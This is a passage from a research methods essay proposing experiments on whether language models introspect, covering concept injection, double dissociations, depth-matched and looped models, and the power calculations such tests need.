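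Experiments on confidence need to rule out the possibility that a model might only recognise that a question is hard. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controls for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, scored the attempt that ended in the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The same comparison would work for a model's stated confidence.

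Gemma 3 27B would be a convenient model to start with, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* has located its gates and Kumaran and colleagues have traced how it rates its confidence. Resetting the gates while the model rates its answers would take little new work. Zou and colleagues propose testing their gate heads next on free-form reports and other kinds of internal change. The evidence so far is mostly behavioural. Naphade and colleagues, for example, found that success on one introspective task does not easily carry over to others. This is slight evidence against a general module, though the tasks could share a module and still differ in their other demands.

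### Double dissociation

If self-report is harder than question answering, an intervention could remove it and leave question answering intact even in a model with no components specialised for self-report. Halving every signal in the network, for example, may push a weak signal below the level the model needs while a strong one stays above it.

In a double dissociation, intervening on one set of components removes only self-report, and intervening on another removes only the comparison task. The difficulty of the tasks can't explain both results.

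The comparison task should differ from the self-report task only in its subject. In the ten-word test, for instance, the researcher could ask which word is in French, keeping the same labels and "none" option. The researcher could then make the French word more or less obvious until accuracy on the two tasks matched.

A search over components can produce a false dissociation. With so many possible groups of heads, an optimiser may find a set whose removal happens to impair one task but not the other, even if the tasks mostly use the same components. Researchers should therefore choose the sets on some prompts and test them on new wordings, new labels and other kinds of self-report.

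*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports half of a double dissociation, since resetting the gates impaired detection much more than naming. However, both are self-reports, and no one has found an intervention that removes naming and spares detection. Among ordinary skills, Li and Subramani found one clear one-way dissociation, in which disabling the components that belonged only to the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks they studied, disabling the components exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Dissociations at the level of heads and MLPs may be rare for any skill, so failing to find one for self-report would be weak evidence against a module.

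### Equal parameters, different depths

Researchers could test the depth hypothesis directly by training two models with different depths but about the same number of parameters in their layers. One model could have 24 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and the other 48 layers and a stream of 2,896. The layers of each would contain about 4.8 billion parameters by the formula 12 × L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the width of the residual stream. Both models would get the same pretraining data in the same order, followed by the same post-training.

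Varying the injection layer would test whether the deeper model's advantage depends on how many layers remain after the injection. In the shallower model, an injection after layer 12 leaves 12 layers. In the deeper model, an injection after layer 24 leaves 24 layers, and one after layer 36 leaves 12. If the number of remaining layers matters most, the deeper model should outperform the shallower one with the injection after layer 24 and lose most of that advantage with the injection after layer 36.

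The deeper model is also narrower. By the earlier estimate, the noise from 100 other active concepts would be 0.16 in the wide model and 0.19 in the narrow one. If the two models score equally, the narrower stream might therefore be cancelling out a benefit of depth. Adding a 24-layer model with a width of 2,896 and a 48-layer model with a width of 4,096 would allow researchers to vary depth and width separately.

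The models may also differ in general ability. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) compares two models of about 7 billion parameters and finds that the 64-layer model predicts text worse than the 32-layer one (a loss of 2.417 against 2.298). A deeper model that scored badly on self-report might therefore just be a worse language model. In smaller models of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that deeper ones predicted text better, although the gains shrank quickly. These results are compatible if extra layers help up to a point and then hurt.

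The 2023 study is a good template for the experiment. It held the parameter count constant within each size class, fine-tuned every model on tasks that require combining familiar words in new ways, and found that better text prediction could not fully explain the deeper models' advantage. A study of self-report would also need to check whether better text prediction explains any advantage from depth. It should include models with fewer than 24 layers, because the gains from depth fell off so fast in the 2023 study that an effect on self-report might already have levelled off by 24 layers.

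Greater depth can also fail to improve accuracy where theory predicts it should. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests six trained models per architecture on a search problem. Doubling the width changed the best accuracy from 53.2% to 53.0% with 12 layers and from 52.8% to 53.4% with 24. The paper concludes that width doesn't raise the maximum accuracy, but in these figures doubling the number of layers doesn't raise it either. A cap on answer length may have limited the accuracy of all the models.

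No one appears to have tested introspective reports in models matched in this way.

### Adding depth by repeating layers

A *looped* transformer runs the same layers several times for each token, which adds computation without adding parameters or narrowing the stream. *CHASE* (2026) shows how to set up the comparisons, using a looped version of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Running 4 layers six times, 6 layers four times or 12 layers twice gives an effective depth of 24. Each looped model can be compared with an unlooped model that has the same number of parameters, and with a 24-layer model that does the same amount of computation. On an arithmetic task, the looped models did better than the unlooped models with the same number of parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found the same for transformers on tasks that combine pieces of knowledge,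 but looping didn't help models store more facts.

*Learning from Recurrence* (2026) shows that a suitable set of models is feasible. Its looped models run one block of 268 million parameters an average of 2, 4, 8 or 32 times, and a control model has no loops. The models averaging 2 and 4 loops used a different optimiser from those averaging 8 and 32, so only comparisons within each pair come close to isolating depth.

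*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) has already tested concept injection in looped models. The experiment ran Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters for one to eight loops and injected a concept during one loop. Net detection tended to rise with the number of loops. But the models detected injections mainly near the last loop, and naming improved only for injections in the last loop. This seems to count against the depth hypothesis, because early injections are followed by the most computation.

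A later study, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026), suggests another explanation. It found that Ouro rebuilds its reportable content in every loop. At the end of each loop, Ouro converts its state into a form close to output words, as its training requires, and the next loop starts from there. A change made in one loop tends to disappear, so an intervention has to continue through all the remaining loops. The early injections of Chen and colleagues may have disappeared before the model could report them. Ouro's training also always used four loops, so its behaviour at eight is hard to interpret.

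Wang and Reid also compared two models of almost equal depth. Huginn runs a small core of layers 16 times, for an effective depth of 68, while their standard Qwen model has 64 separate layers. Huginn could put its own computed content into words 98% of the time, but it named injected content on none of 97 trials. Ouro, which learned to produce readable output after every loop, could name injected content. Depth alone was therefore not enough, and how the intermediate states are trained seems to matter. This evidence is tentative because Huginn and Ouro differ in many other ways.

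Extra loops may not be equivalent to extra layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that each loop tends to repeat the stages of an ordinary network, and that in many models the state at each layer settles towards a fixed value. Once it has settled, further loops change it little. Adding new layers might therefore improve self-report even if adding loops does not.

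These studies also show why a depth test should score the model's reports rather than what a probe can read, since a probe can find information the model may not use. In Ouro, a probe picked the best of several candidate answers 40% of the time from the first loop's activations and 63% of the time from the third loop's, compared with 28% for guessing. Kirin found no evidence that the model uses this information. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between probes and the model's own judgements narrowed as they added loops, partly because the probes got worse.

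### How many trials and how many models

Suppose the 24-layer model detects 30% of injections, the 48-layer model detects 40%, and neither raises false alarms. Researchers usually want a test that claims a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and that finds a real difference of this size 80% of the time. The number of independent trials needed for each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

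where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4,

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

So about 350 trials per model would do, if every trial were independent.

Trials that use the same concept are not independent. Gemma 3 27B detects some concepts every time and others never, so a second trial with "garlic" reveals little that the first did not. If ρ is the share of the variation between trials that comes from differences between concepts, and each concept gets m trials, the number of trials has to grow by a factor of

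1 + (m − 1)ρ

In Gemma, the gap between well-detected concepts (66.1% on average) and poorly detected ones (8.8%) accounts for about 35% of the variation. Concepts also differ within each group, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for ρ. With seven trials per concept, the factor is 4, and testing each model takes about 1,400 trials across 200 concepts.

Running more trials on each concept can't make up for having too few concepts. At ρ = 0.5, trials on 50 concepts can never provide more information than 50/0.5 = 100 independent trials, which would detect the 10-point difference only about a third of the time. Chen and colleagues ran 64 trials on each of 50 concepts. If ρ was 0.5 in their models, those 3,200 trials were equivalent to about 98 independent ones. Testing both models on the same concepts would help if the same ones were easy for both, because the differences between concepts would partly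 cancel. But this can't be assumed, since Gemma did best with concrete concepts and Opus 4.1 with abstract ones.

The analysis should also account for correlated results. Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so Kirin calculates margins of error by resampling whole questions rather than single answers. For injections, researchers would likewise resample whole concepts.

Even perfect measurements of two models can't show that depth caused the difference between them, because training runs of the same design start from different random weights and end up with somewhat different abilities. Suppose the standard deviation of detection rates across such runs is 5 points. The difference between one 24-layer run and one 48-layer run has a standard deviation of √2 × 5, or about 7 points. If depth had no effect, a gap of 10 points or more would still appear in about 16% of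 comparisons, however many concepts the researchers tested.

One run of each design also gives no estimate of this variation. If the experiment uses enough concepts to make other noise negligible, five runs at each depth would give just under 80% power, and six would give more.

Training twelve 5-billion-parameter models would be expensive, but smaller ones could work. *The Depth Delusion* covers 30 models, from 27 million to 7 billion parameters. Hahami and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to teach a 1-billion-parameter Llama to locate injections, so a dozen models of that size with identical fine-tuning might be enough. The experiment would then show how well models of different depths can *learn* to report, which may differ from how well they report without such training.

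### Moving the injection within one model

Within one model, a researcher can vary the number of layers left after an injection by injecting at different layers, but the same vector also has different effects at different layers. Rubin and colleagues found that their model's accuracy fell by more than half when the injection moved from layer 0 to layer 6, but they warn that vectors of equal relative length may not be equally disruptive. At layer 6, the model located 42.8% of concept vectors but only 32.6% of random ones, so the kind of vector matters as well as its length.

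A better test would hold the behavioural effect constant. For example, injecting "bread" at layer 10 with a strength of 2 might make a model mention bread in 60% of its replies to neutral questions, while a strength of 1.2 might have the same effect at layer 30. The test would compare detection accuracy at those two settings. A gradual fall in accuracy as the injection moved to later layers would support the depth hypothesis. A sudden drop at one layer would suggest that the injection had passed a component that has to read it. If the drop came at different layers for different reports, that would suggest several such components.

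The match depends on which effect is chosen. A late injection can push the word "bread" into the answer directly and change little else, while an early one with the same effect on the answer may have changed much more in the layers between. Matching the injections on a second effect, such as loss of fluency, would show whether the result depends on this choice.

Another design leaves the injection in place but replaces the outputs of some higher layers with their values from a run without the injection, so that fewer layers can process the change. If only the number of working layers matters, the choice of layers to replace should make little difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* did this one layer at a time and found that layer 45's MLP mattered most, which counts against the idea that all layers contribute equally. Replacing groups of layers of different sizes would be a stronger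 test.

### Internal changes against matched text

Singh and colleagues' gaslight prompts and injections both alter a model's activations, but by different amounts and in different directions. A tighter comparison would use a text that moves the stream as far along the concept vector as the injection does. In the earlier toy example, injecting "bread" raised the stream's dot product with the vector (1, 2, 2) to 16. A sentence about baking might take the stream to (2, 5, 2), which also gives 16. Experimenters would then ask the model whether the change came from the text or from an injection.

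The match shouldn't be perfect. If the text left every position in exactly the same state as the injection, every higher layer would compute the same thing in both cases, and no model could distinguish them. The model has to detect the injection from the mismatch between its state and the surrounding text, so the researcher should match the strength of the "bread" representation and leave that mismatch in place.

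A high score could still mislead, because injected vectors may leave a statistical trace that ordinary text never produces. Singh and colleagues note that a simple detector could then identify the source, even though a genuine monitor might not. The test is therefore better for showing whether there is privileged access to explain than for choosing between the three hypotheses.

Another useful check is to keep the injection fixed and change the examples in the prompt. A report that depends on the injected state should mostly stay the same. Konrad ran this check in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, using reports about emotion-like states in three open models. Examples taken from a different intervention pulled the reports towards that intervention's answers. Telling the models explicitly which mechanism to report on reduced the pull.

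### Training on interventions

A model can report an internal state accurately by relying on information that usually accompanies the state, rather than on the state itself. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen, and that training on interventions makes models rely less on the correlated information.

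A hypothetical example shows why such training should help. Suppose a model must report whether an internal signal is high or low, and the wording of the prompt predicts the right answer 90% of the time. A model that reads only the words scores 90%, so ordinary training does little to reward using the signal. The researcher then sets the signal at random on half of the training trials, leaves the text unchanged, and grades the model's report against the new value. On those trials the words predict the right answer 50% of the time, so a model that relies on them averages 70% overall, while one that reads the signal can still reach 100%.

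*Interchange intervention training* uses a similar idea. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the method as swapping activations between inputs during training and penalising the network if information that should be irrelevant affects the result.

Training on interventions must not create a new bypass. If the injected vector also makes the word "high" more likely, the model can answer correctly without reading the signal. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* recommends interventions that could plausibly produce a correct report only through the state itself. Arbitrary labels that change from prompt to prompt would help, because no fixed vector could favour the right label every time.

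*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks for grounded self-reports in models that weren't trained to report. The models learned only to make decisions based on simple preferences, and some then described those preferences faithfully. In the faithful models, the preferences were represented in about the same place as the apparent mechanisms of self-report. The method can distinguish groups of models but can't yet tell whether a particular model's report is grounded.

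Training on interventions can show that a model is able to learn to detect a signal, but not that it already did so before training. If the training also improved reports of unrelated signals, that would still point to a shared monitor. Training the 24-layer and 48-layer models in the same way would also make their comparison fairer, because neither could score well from the prompt alone.
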